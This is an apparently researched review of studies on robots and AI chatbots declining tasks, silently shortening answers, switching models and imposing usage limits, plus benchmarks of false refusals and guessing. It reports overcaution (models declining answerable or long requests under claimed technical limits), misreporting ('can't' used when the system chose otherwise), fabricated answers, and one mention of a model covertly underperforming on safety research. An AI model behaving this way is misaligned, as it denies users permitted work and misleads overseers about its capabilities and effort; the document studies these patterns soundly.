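Chatbots sometimes decline in ways that come close to refusing a task as wasteful. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia, and some models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4.1, declined because the text was too long or complex. The models presented this as a technical limit, and some didn't offer a shortened version. Users can't tell from such a reply whether the model is unable to produce the text or has been trained not to produce that much output. The study did not record how users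 reacted.

An explanation based on cost may not work like one based on missing information. If a chatbot says "I couldn't find enough information," the user has little to argue with unless she has the information herself. A user who reads "This would use $600 of computing" learns that the task is possible, and she can reply that the result is worth $600 to her or that someone else is paying. The cost explanation might make the refusal seem more reasonable but also make her more likely to override it. A satisfaction score would measure only the first effect. To detect the second, researchers would have to vary the reason given for refusing the same request, offer a button to proceed anyway, and count how many people pressed it.

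## Robots that say they cannot carry out a command

When a robot says it cannot carry out a command, a person standing beside it can often see the obstacle, and sometimes has more information about it than the robot does. Chatbot users often have little to check such a claim against. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether AI models for robots decline commands they should not attempt, includes the command "Pick up the warm cup." The robot should respond that it can't tell from its camera image which cup is warm. A person in the kitchen can touch the cups, then point to the warm one or pick it up herself.

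When users can see the task and do it by hand, they can more easily correct a robot's mistaken refusal, or get around it. Doing the job themselves counts as helping the robot if it asked them to take over, and as a workaround if it didn't. They may also doubt the robot's explanation, for example when it says a cup is too heavy but the cup looks light.

These advantages depend on the user being able to see and fix the problem. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a real navigation robot over three weeks, and limits in its path planning sometimes left it stuck. They had to call for help and explain the problem before actors moved the robot by hand. Several said they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers to do this, especially with such a heavy robot.

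Most research on robots' refusals uses written scenes, videos or games, and records what people think of the robot. The few studies with a real robot in the room are small or concern slightly different problems.

### Commands that are both impossible and wrong

A robot that has two reasons to refuse a command can mislead the user by giving only one. *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice asking a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password to his computer. The robot's arms are too weak to carry a backpack, and helping her would be wrong. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, Alice may infer that it would otherwise have helped, and look for a stronger robot. If it says only that helping would be wrong, she may infer that it can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons avoids these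 inferences, but the remark about its arms may make the moral objection sound less serious.

To find out which reasons for refusing people prefer, the researchers showed videos of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to 97 Americans. The robot stood between a sleeping victim called Gabby and a man or woman who ordered it to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabby. The robot put its chance of failure at 10% for pushing, 50% for dropping and 100% for throwing. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, to vary how wrong the order was. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best of four refusals for each.

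| Reasons given in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
| --- | --- |
| Wrongness only | 132 |
| Wrongness and incapacity | 126 |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 |
| Incapacity only | 13 |

Almost all participants wanted the robot to object to the order, and they split evenly on whether it should also mention its limits. The difficulty of the task barely changed this. Even when the robot was certain to fail, participants chose a reply that mentioned only its inability 5 times out of 97. One participant who wanted both reasons noted that a user might someday ask the robot to throw something away. Another thought that users would stop insisting if they heard the task was impossible. Participants had no chance to insist themselves, because they were choosing the robot's reply to someone else.

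The experiment probably understates the value of explaining incapacity. The researchers had told participants beforehand which movements were difficult for the robot, so this reason gave them no new information. Participants also rated even the mildest orders as fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the results provide little evidence about innocent requests, where "I can't" does not compete with a moral objection.

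The point about misleading inferences does apply here. Suppose a delivery robot declines a trip because the lift is broken, and the trip would also use more battery than the parcel justifies. If the robot mentions only the lift, the user will reasonably wait for the repair and ask again. When the robot then mentions the battery, she may doubt that the lift was the real reason for the first refusal.

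### Offering another way to do it

For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave ten written scenes to 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine. In one scene, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants read one of three responses to each scene. In the crate scene, the robot either lifted the crate despite the risk of dropping it, said it was worried that lifting it could harm someone, or said it couldn't lift it safely but could bring a dolly.

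Across all ten scenes, trust averaged 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. Participants judged the refusals with an alternative safest. Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked how appropriate each response was, but they report no averages for that question and no separate trust ratings for the crate.

The refusals to lift the crate are at least partly refusals to avoid harm, because overloading a robot can cause harm and the robot does lift the crate in the version where it complies. The other nine scenes were also clearly risky, so the low rating for compliance is unsurprising. The study didn't include a plain "I can't lift that", so we can't tell how much the dolly helped. The two refusals were rated only 0.09 points apart, and both said more than a bare "no".

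The dolly may affect what the supervisor does next more than it affects how much she trusts the robot. If the dolly gets the crate to the same place a few minutes later, she has little to gain by insisting, whereas an expression of concern does not move the crate.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained software agents in a simulation with the same kinds of response. Agents that could neither ask for clarification nor propose an alternative were much worse at judging when to refuse. They scored 0.46, compared with 0.81 for agents with the full set of responses, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals. The human partner in the simulation was a set of equations, so these results don't show how people would react.

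A second study of an imagined scene similarly found that people preferred a robot that refused an unsafe order to one that obeyed it. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 people recruited from US Navy research centres to compare two warehouse robots. One obeyed an order to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit, while the other answered, "Sorry, I can't do that", and cited safety regulations. Participants rated the second robot more trustworthy, 3.75 to 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 5. They also rated it somewhat less predictable, though their predictability ratings varied widely.

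Here "can't" meant "not allowed to", since the robot could easily have moved the pallet. The refusal was also clearly right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that unwarranted refusals could make people trust a robot less than one that always obeys, but neither study tested this.

*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes an example closer to a waste refusal. A user carries a handheld robot between stacks of coloured tiles and a board, and the robot places the tiles in a pattern. Once the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick up another and points to the red stack. The gesture shows the user what to do next, and she can check it against the board.

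### Showing the problem through movement

A robot can also show through movement what is stopping it. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018), a simulated robot grips a cup too heavy to lift. Its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, as if straining. The same method produced movements for a locked cabinet, a locked door handle, and a shelf that would not move forwards or sideways.

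The method works out what the rest of the robot's body should do when the hand is stuck. Let v be the movement the hand would have made if the task had succeeded, such as straight up for the cup. Let u be the movement of another part of the body, such as the elbow, and θ the angle between u and v. The computer looks for a motion that minimises the sum, over the elbow, shoulder and base, of

−‖u‖ ‖v‖ (cos θ)^k

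while keeping the hand in place, avoiding collisions and penalising jerky movement. The expression is lowest when the other parts move far and in the direction the hand should have gone. A larger k puts more weight on direction. Simply copying the joint positions of a successful lift worked badly, because it made the elbow go down.

Kwon and colleagues showed videos to 120 people online. Half saw the straining movement, and half saw the robot repeatedly reach for the object and back away. In the group that saw the straining movement, 95% picked the robot's goal from four options, compared with 60% of the other group. They also ranked the true cause higher among five possible causes, at 2.0 on average compared with 3.0. These results show what people understood, which is more useful than knowing whether they liked the movement, because someone who realises that the door is locked can go and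 find the key.

Participants also said they would be more willing to help the robot and work with it again. They saw the robot only in a video, so they could not do either.

A robot's persuasive movements could make a mistaken refusal harder to correct. The robot acts out straining three times after concluding that it can't do the task. A viewer might mistake this for three more attempts and think the robot has stronger evidence than it does.

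### When the user cannot see the reason

A robot working in another room has to communicate in words. In a different paper also called *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot put off a request for help because it was evacuating someone the player could not see. Half the players read "I'm busy," and the others read that the robot couldn't come because it first had to help someone leave the building. In both cases the robot arrived 30 seconds later, so it delayed its help but did not refuse it.

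Trust, rated from 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to 4.3 after "I'm busy" and to 4.7 after the explanation. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. In Nahar's chatbot experiment, giving a reason immediately raised satisfaction with a rare refusal. In the robot game, the benefit appeared only after the robot resumed helping, perhaps because its later behaviour made the explanation easier to believe.

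A longer questionnaire gives less support for this recovery. Trust fell by 6.4 points between the start and the end of the session without an explanation, and by 5.8 points with one. The two falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. The players had to use the robot for some fires even if they distrusted it, so the game could not show whether distrust would have led them to work alone.

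The robot in the game could have come, but had a more urgent task. People may find such choices harder to forgive than genuine inability. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated military mission in which a partner led participants into a hazard. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity recovered. When it explained that it had knowingly taken a faster but riskier route, only the ratings of its ability recovered. The results were the same for human and robot partners. The partner was explaining harm that had already happened, not refusing a command, but the results suggest that designers may be tempted to have a robot say "I can't" when it has really put something else first, because that may preserve more trust.

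### People in the same room as a robot

In *How can a robot signal its incapability to perform a certain task*, Lohan, Deshmukh and Aylett (2014) observed how ten people behaved around a real robot that could not come to them. The participants marked an exam at a desk while the robot, Alex, brought them a message and a phone call. In the second half, Alex stayed at its charging point because its battery was low, so participants had to walk over and use the tablet on its body to answer the call. A researcher secretly controlled what the robot did and said.

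Five participants heard a neutral version, in which Alex mentioned its low battery once, when greeting them. The other five heard Alex apologise and explain the problem with every task. Compared with the first half, the apology group spent more time close to the robot, while the neutral group kept farther away. Lohan and colleagues take the closeness as a sign that people accepted the apologetic robot and felt comfortable with it. They tested the change within each group but did not compare the groups directly.

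With five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect. The apologetic version also repeated the reason more often and gave a fuller instruction for answering the call, so the apology itself may not explain the results. Participants who heard the apologetic version tended to take longer to get up for the call than in the first half, although this difference was not significant. Lohan and colleagues suggest that these participants felt less pressure to respond. That could be a drawback when a robot needs a person to act.

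*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) used a larger sample of 54 people, but its robot failed at tasks instead of refusing them. A real robot arm worked with each person on puzzles, and at set points it froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. In one version, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to make any repairs needed. In a third, it named the problem and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece itself.

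Participants rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure, even if it left them to fix the problem. Trust and perceived intelligence also fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in different ways. This is some evidence that people adjust to a limitation they can predict, contrary to what Ammari and colleagues inferred from students' use of ChatGPT. But the study measured only ratings, and a robot that drops a piece has attempted the task rather than declined it.

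### Whether people could insist

None of these studies let people override a robot that said it could not carry out a command. Participants who watched videos or read scenes could only judge the robot's reply, and Webb's players had to wait. Lohan's participants could walk to the robot but could not order it to leave the charger.

In an older experiment with real robots, *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), a robot protested aloud at a command, and the operator could force it to comply. In the initial results, operators behaved much the same whether or not the robot looked humanoid. But the protest was not about feasibility. Forcing a robot to comply gets the task done only if the robot is able to do it, and otherwise just confirms that it can't.

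## AI services that shorten answers, switch models or impose limits

A chatbot can do less than the user asked and still produce something that looks like an answer, so the shortfall can be harder to notice than when a robot declines to lift a crate. Companies that sell AI by subscription have a reason to economise on computing, because subscribers usually pay the same each month however much they use. Most of the evidence on how users respond comes from public posts, which record opinions and a few individual actions, but the companies have also released occasional usage figures, which record behaviour.

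### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

Digital Trends reprinted a complaint that Rohit Krishnan, a ChatGPT user, posted on X on 28 November 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had replied that a file was too long to convert, that it couldn't read a link and that it wasn't allowed to read a program file. It had also written only the first three lines of a table. The reply about the long file may have been a refusal on grounds of waste that looked like an inability. The short table was a reduction, but hardly a silent one, because the missing lines were easy to notice. Krishnan blamed safety training, not cost, for all four responses.

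On 8 December 2023, OpenAI responded through ChatGPT's X account to complaints that GPT-4 was "getting lazier". It said it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any such change (OpenAI, 2023). In a follow-up post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, the company added that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice. By February 2024, its chief executive thought the problem was largely fixed (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

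Neither of the December posts explained why the answers had become shorter or by how much, so users proposed their own theories. One wondered whether the model was imitating people's low mood in winter, and another asked whether users were simply expecting more of it. OpenAI's statement also allowed for a more ordinary explanation, that the 11 November update had caused the problem and people took two or three weeks to notice.

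One user's reported workaround was to tell ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" and ask it to write out the entire thing. The request for the full text might have worked without the false excuse.

### Tips and threats

Other users promised the model money. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* describes an informal test on X in which the programmer thebes asked ChatGPT for code and got better answers when she pretended she would tip. The evidence that spread online was that the answers got longer. Length is relevant when users complain about missing code, but a longer answer may just contain more padding.

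Researchers who checked whether the answers were correct found much less benefit from offering tips. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) added a sentence about tipping to questions from 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT they tested, was right 78.0% of the time when the user said she wouldn't tip and 78.1% to 78.3% of the time when she offered $1 to $1,000. The smallest of three open models improved from 35.3% to 52.0% with an offer of $1, while the largest fell from 63.1% with no tip to 56.9% with an offer of $1,000.

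Max Woolf tested threats as well on his blog, minimaxir (2024). He asked GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters, offering rewards from $500 to world peace and threatening penalties from a fine to death, and generated 30 stories for each of 100 combinations. Some combinations produced lengths closer to 200, but most of the differences he tested could easily have been due to chance. He then had GPT-4 write one news article for each combination and grade the results. He found no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither a reward nor a threat. Woolf called the results inconclusive, though he still suspected some effect. With 100 combinations, a few will do well by luck, which may explain why some users trust a favourite phrase.

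Politeness and emotional language are no more dependable. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton business school, found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it, and that the effect was hard to predict. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional phrases usually changed average accuracy only slightly, with effects that varied by task and model.

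*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests of promised pay. It tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a table, and ran each task 20 times per prompt. The models got 68.1% right when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. The difference, about 18 answers out of 3,680, was not statistically significant.

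Models that reason before they answer can reason for a longer or shorter time, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a language model always works at its maximum and has no effort that a promise of money could change. The experiment also capped each answer, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which left limited room for extra work. The tasks had short answers, so the experiment didn't test whether a tip would get a model to write out a whole table, which is what users wanted in 2023.

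If a user receives three lines of a table, promises a $200 tip and then gets the full table, the tip may not be the reason, because the user has also asked twice. If a second request succeeds half the time even without a tip, half of the people who try tipping will be convinced that it works.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as "a single auto-switching system". For each message, a program called a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering, which it was meant to use when reasoning might help. Paying users could also select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. Sending an easy question to the fast model saves time and money and loses little. But sending it a hard question was a silent reduction, because the user got a quick answer and might never learn that a better one was available.

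The technology site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it.

Part of the anger was about OpenAI withdrawing older models at the same time, and had little to do with reasoning effort. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a user who had relied on one of those models, GPT-4o, for roleplay and emotional nuance.

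OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, with up to 3,000 Thinking messages a week. Users could also hover over a button to see which model had answered. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. OpenAI later gave 15 days' notice of the removal, from 29 January to 13 February 2026.

The share of $20 Plus subscribers who used reasoning models rose from 7% to 24% with the router, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. This counts against the suspicion that the router existed to ration reasoning, since most subscribers had evidently not been choosing the slower model themselves. The router could still have given worse service to people who had previously picked the strongest model for everything, and they were probably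 more likely than most to notice and complain.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching models for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. They would get the fast model unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo attributed it to cost. If only 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning when they had to select it, few free users are likely to. Making people select reasoning themselves can therefore reduce the computing they receive by more than a router does, even though the system refuses no requests.

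Paying users kept the router longer. OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March, according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. When OpenAI began testing this in September 2025, it said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Since August 2026, free and Go users have had unlimited text chats, subject to guardrails against abuse, and a Think button for harder questions.

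### Usage limits

A usage limit applies regardless of whether a particular request is worthwhile. The request that exceeds the limit may be the user's most valuable of the week, so she has to decide in advance which requests to use her allowance for.

In July 2025, Anthropic told Claude subscribers that it would add weekly limits to the existing limits, which reset every five hours. In the email, reproduced as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic estimated that the change would affect fewer than 5% of users and complained of account sharing, reselling, and people running Claude in the background around the clock. In posts quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic added that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". Like someone who overrides a shared computer's refusal to run a wasteful task, this user benefited from work that mostly used other people's resources.

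The email is evidence that users shared accounts, but not that the weekly limits caused it, because the sharing came first. Users may have been responding to the price or to the five-hour limits. Anthropic did not say how many people shared accounts.

Subscribers learned of another change only after it had affected them. In March 2026, after days of complaints, an Anthropic employee explained on X that five-hour allowances now ran out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. He estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had publicly offered double usage outside those same hours (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

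Companies have also loosened limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the coding tool's weekly allowances by 50%. In July, OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour limit on Codex, its coding tool. One user noticed that the limit was no longer displayed and asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, whether the company had removed it or only stopped showing it. According to Android Authority (2026), OpenAI restored the limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, saying this would let it manage resources and keep weekly usage generous.

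An announced limit doesn't help users plan much if they can't tell how much work it allows. In *Codex “5 hours” usage limit feels misleading and unacceptable for paid users* (2026), a subscriber had read "5 hours" as working time and found that the allowance could run out in about one hour. In November, OpenAI told users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests and that they would now reach their limits sooner, but it gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026) in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. From December, Codex, Work (an agent for longer tasks) and ordinary chats, except those with the fast model, share one allowance. OpenAI measures the allowance in tokens and had not disclosed its size when Keverenge (2026) described the plan in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. A user quoted in TechRadar's *‘I’m already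 down 25% in seven minutes!’* would have run out in under half an hour at that rate.

### Switching, extra accounts and rationing

9to5Mac explains that users who reach OpenAI's limits can wait or buy credits. Some people switch services instead. In *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026), The AI Downside, a site that collects complaints about AI, quotes users of the forum Hacker News who had cancelled Claude or Cursor, another coding tool, and moved to Codex or DeepSeek. They also complained about prices, unannounced model changes and unreliable apps, so limits were only part of the reason. Three days after that article appeared, OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit, which also applied to Plus subscribers who had moved to Codex to escape Claude's limits.

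These posts show that some people switch, but they don't show how many. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 15 of 170 written responses about frustrations with chatbots mentioned usage limits, while made-up answers and censorship each came up more often. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people who used several AI models, but they kept diaries for only four days, which was too short to show how they responded to price changes.

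Some users hold more than one account. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs AI agents, describes set-ups in which the software automatically sends a request to a second account with the same provider when the first has used up its allowance. The software can also misread why a request failed, because a busy server, a brief limit and an exhausted weekly allowance can all produce the same error code. An agent may therefore spend minutes retrying a request that cannot succeed for two days.

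Rationing by users is harder to see because it happens before the system declines anything. In *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026), people trying AI tools for 3D modelling avoided some features to save credits. One asked, "If I click it, will it eat up more credits?" Casual users assumed, without testing this, that further attempts would not be worth the credits. In effect, they rejected their own requests as wasteful, probably wrongly in some cases, since the tools may have been able to do more than they expected.

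Users who save their allowance can also lose out when a company resets it early. In The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), one user describes saving usage for later in the week and being disappointed when an unexpected reset made the saving pointless. OpenAI also offers resets that users can save until they need them, which avoids this problem.

### Telling a cost decision from a fault

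Users who reach an announced limit know that the company imposed it, but those who get a silent reduction may not know whether it was deliberate. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened the time at the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February. Users at the Standard and Extended settings could not have worked out from the answers whether their reduction was intended.

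The right response depends on why the service seems worse. If the company made the change deliberately, the user can choose a longer setting, pay more or leave. A fault is worth reporting, and an imagined decline needs no response. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) quotes a three-year user of Perplexity, an AI search service, who found its answers "way shorter". The site warns that such posts are not a survey, and this one does not show whether Perplexity was saving money, had a fault or had changed at all.

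Silent reductions in quality can also have causes other than cost. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) associated undisclosed poor work by GPT-6 Astra with the model's ethical doubts.

A company may prefer not to tell users about a reduction in service, since those who don't notice it won't complain. But saying nothing also makes a harmless explanation harder to believe later, which may be one reason so many users suspected that the GPT-5 router was meant to cut costs.

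OpenAI has been more open about switching users to smaller models in some products than in others. In November 2025, Codex began offering users a smaller model, with up to four times as much usage, when they reached 90% of their five-hour limit. In March 2026, ChatGPT began moving paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model that did not appear in the model menu. OpenAI described the change in its release notes, which most users presumably don't read. Codex users can save their last 10% for the hardest job and use the smaller model for the rest, but ChatGPT users may not know to plan ahead.

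## How often an AI is right that a task cannot be done

A user who gets an outright refusal knows there is something to dispute, unlike one whose task was silently reduced. Whether she should dispute it depends on how often the system is right when it declines. Insisting makes sense if the system often declines tasks it can do. By the override calculation, it can also make sense with a fairly reliable system if an attempt takes little time or money. Few users see enough refusals to judge how reliable they are, so the best evidence comes from researchers who give systems tasks whose feasibility they already know. These tests don't measure how users respond.

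To test whether an AI recognizes tasks that cannot be done, some researchers ask it questions that have no answer, such as how a printer from an invented brand works. Others take a computer task that an AI agent can complete and remove a tool the task requires. To find refusals of feasible tasks, researchers count how often the system declines questions it should be able to answer.

### Two error rates

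A system's false attempt rate is the share of impossible tasks it attempts, and its false refusal rate is the share of feasible tasks it declines. Making a system decline more often usually lowers the false attempt rate and raises the false refusal rate.

Suppose a user gives the same 100 tasks to two systems, and 80 of the tasks are feasible. The numbers are invented.

| | Cautious system | Bold system |
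| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks declined | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Feasible tasks declined | 16 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| False attempt rate | 10% | 50% |
| False refusal rate | 20% | 2.5% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 16 of 34 (47%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The cautious system is much better at spotting impossible tasks, but almost half of its refusals are wrong, so its users have more reason to insist that it try. The bold system is usually right when it declines, but on ten impossible tasks it either wastes effort or makes up results.

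The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how many of the requested tasks are impossible. If half of the 100 tasks were impossible, the cautious system would decline 45 impossible tasks and 10 feasible ones, and only 18% of its refusals would be wrong. A test with many impossible tasks therefore makes refusals look more reliable than they are for someone who mostly asks for feasible tasks.

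### Chatbots of 2024 and early 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. A model could pass by declining, but also by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

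The models often answered anyway. Their scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but that this does not show in their answers.

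When the models abstained, they were generally right to. But Kirichenko and colleagues built some of their maths and science sets by copying answerable questions and deleting the background information from the copies, so half the questions in those sets were unanswerable. A much smaller share of most people's requests is probably impossible, so more of the refusals they get would be wrong, as a proportion.

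Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured false refusals. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. They assumed that the models had seen the articles in training, and so counted every refusal as false. These are the results for four of the 13 models:

| Model | Questions declined | Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | Right answers, as a share of all questions |
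| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.03% | 37.30% | 30.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% |

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Meta model tested, had the lowest share of wrong answers of the 13 models, but it declined more than half of the questions. It declined only 8.93% of the requests for longer answers, which Bang and colleagues drew from better-known topics. A model's false refusal rate can therefore vary a lot with the request.

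A false refusal in this test means only that the answer was on Wikipedia. The model may not have learned it, so insisting might have produced a wrong answer. Out of every 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 32 more than Llama 3.1 70B but got only about 10 more right. If a user had pressed Llama 3.1 for those 32 answers and it had done as well as Llama 3.3, about 30% would have been right. This estimate is rough because the models also differ in training, but it suggests that insisting would mainly have helped users who could check the answers.

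### How often current models guess

The models in those two studies are now old. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current benchmark of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. To measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, the firm divides the model's wrong answers by all its responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals.

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

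These rates are easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. The firm also publishes how many questions some models get right and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Together, these figures give the approximate outcomes for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
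| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, because it knows so much. About 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are wrong. A rise in the guessing rate, like that from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on.

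A model with a low guessing rate can also make many false refusals. By the same formula, the *HalluLens* results give a guessing rate of 17% for Llama 3.1 405B and 91% for GPT-4o. The Llama model scores far better, but it declined more than half of the questions and got far fewer right than GPT-4o.

All the questions in the Artificial Analysis test have known answers, so a model that declines one can be right that it doesn't know the answer, even though the question is answerable. Of every 100 questions in the test, Claude Fable 5.2 must get right at least 21 that Gemini 4 Carbon does not. Carbon answered about 5 in every 100 wrongly, so at least 16 of those 21 must be among the 37 or so that it declined or partly answered. A user who gets one of these refusals would often do better to ask another model than to insist.

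Raising a model's effort setting may also make it more likely to guess. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that longer reasoning improved models' accuracy but generally made them worse at abstaining.

### Agents with a missing tool

An agent that attempts an impossible task can waste far more than a chatbot that guesses at a fact, because the agent may take many steps before failing. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop in time. They had three models complete ordinary agent tasks, such as customer service for shops and airlines, and noted which tools every successful run had used. They then removed those tools, which produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Reviewers checked 283 and agreed that 94.7% were impossible. The rest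 could still be done with another tool.

Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to reply "STOP" if it was not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. A small model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family did worst, carrying on with 73.9%. On the shop and airline tasks, one model carried on 99.1% of the time. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.5, so the best current agents may do better. The test was also easier than many real situations, because the agents could compare the task with their list of tools. In *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop often appeared only after work had begun.

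Some of these errors may have been reasonable replies in the wrong format. The largest Qwen model did slightly worse with reasoning switched on, partly because it tended to suggest outside services to the user instead of replying "STOP". A user might well prefer such a suggestion.

Separating planning from doing greatly reduced how often models carried on with impossible tasks. A mid-sized Qwen model working alone carried on with 57.8% of them. When it only planned the work and another model did it, the pair carried on with 2.6% to 4.1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list what the task requires, which exposes a missing tool early. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so a planner that stopped at every task would score perfectly.

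GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it correctly stopped and 6,000 when it carried on and failed. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, 6,000 tokens would cost at most six cents, so a user who insisted on an attempt would waste very little. But Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, and a futile attempt at a task of that size would be worth preventing.

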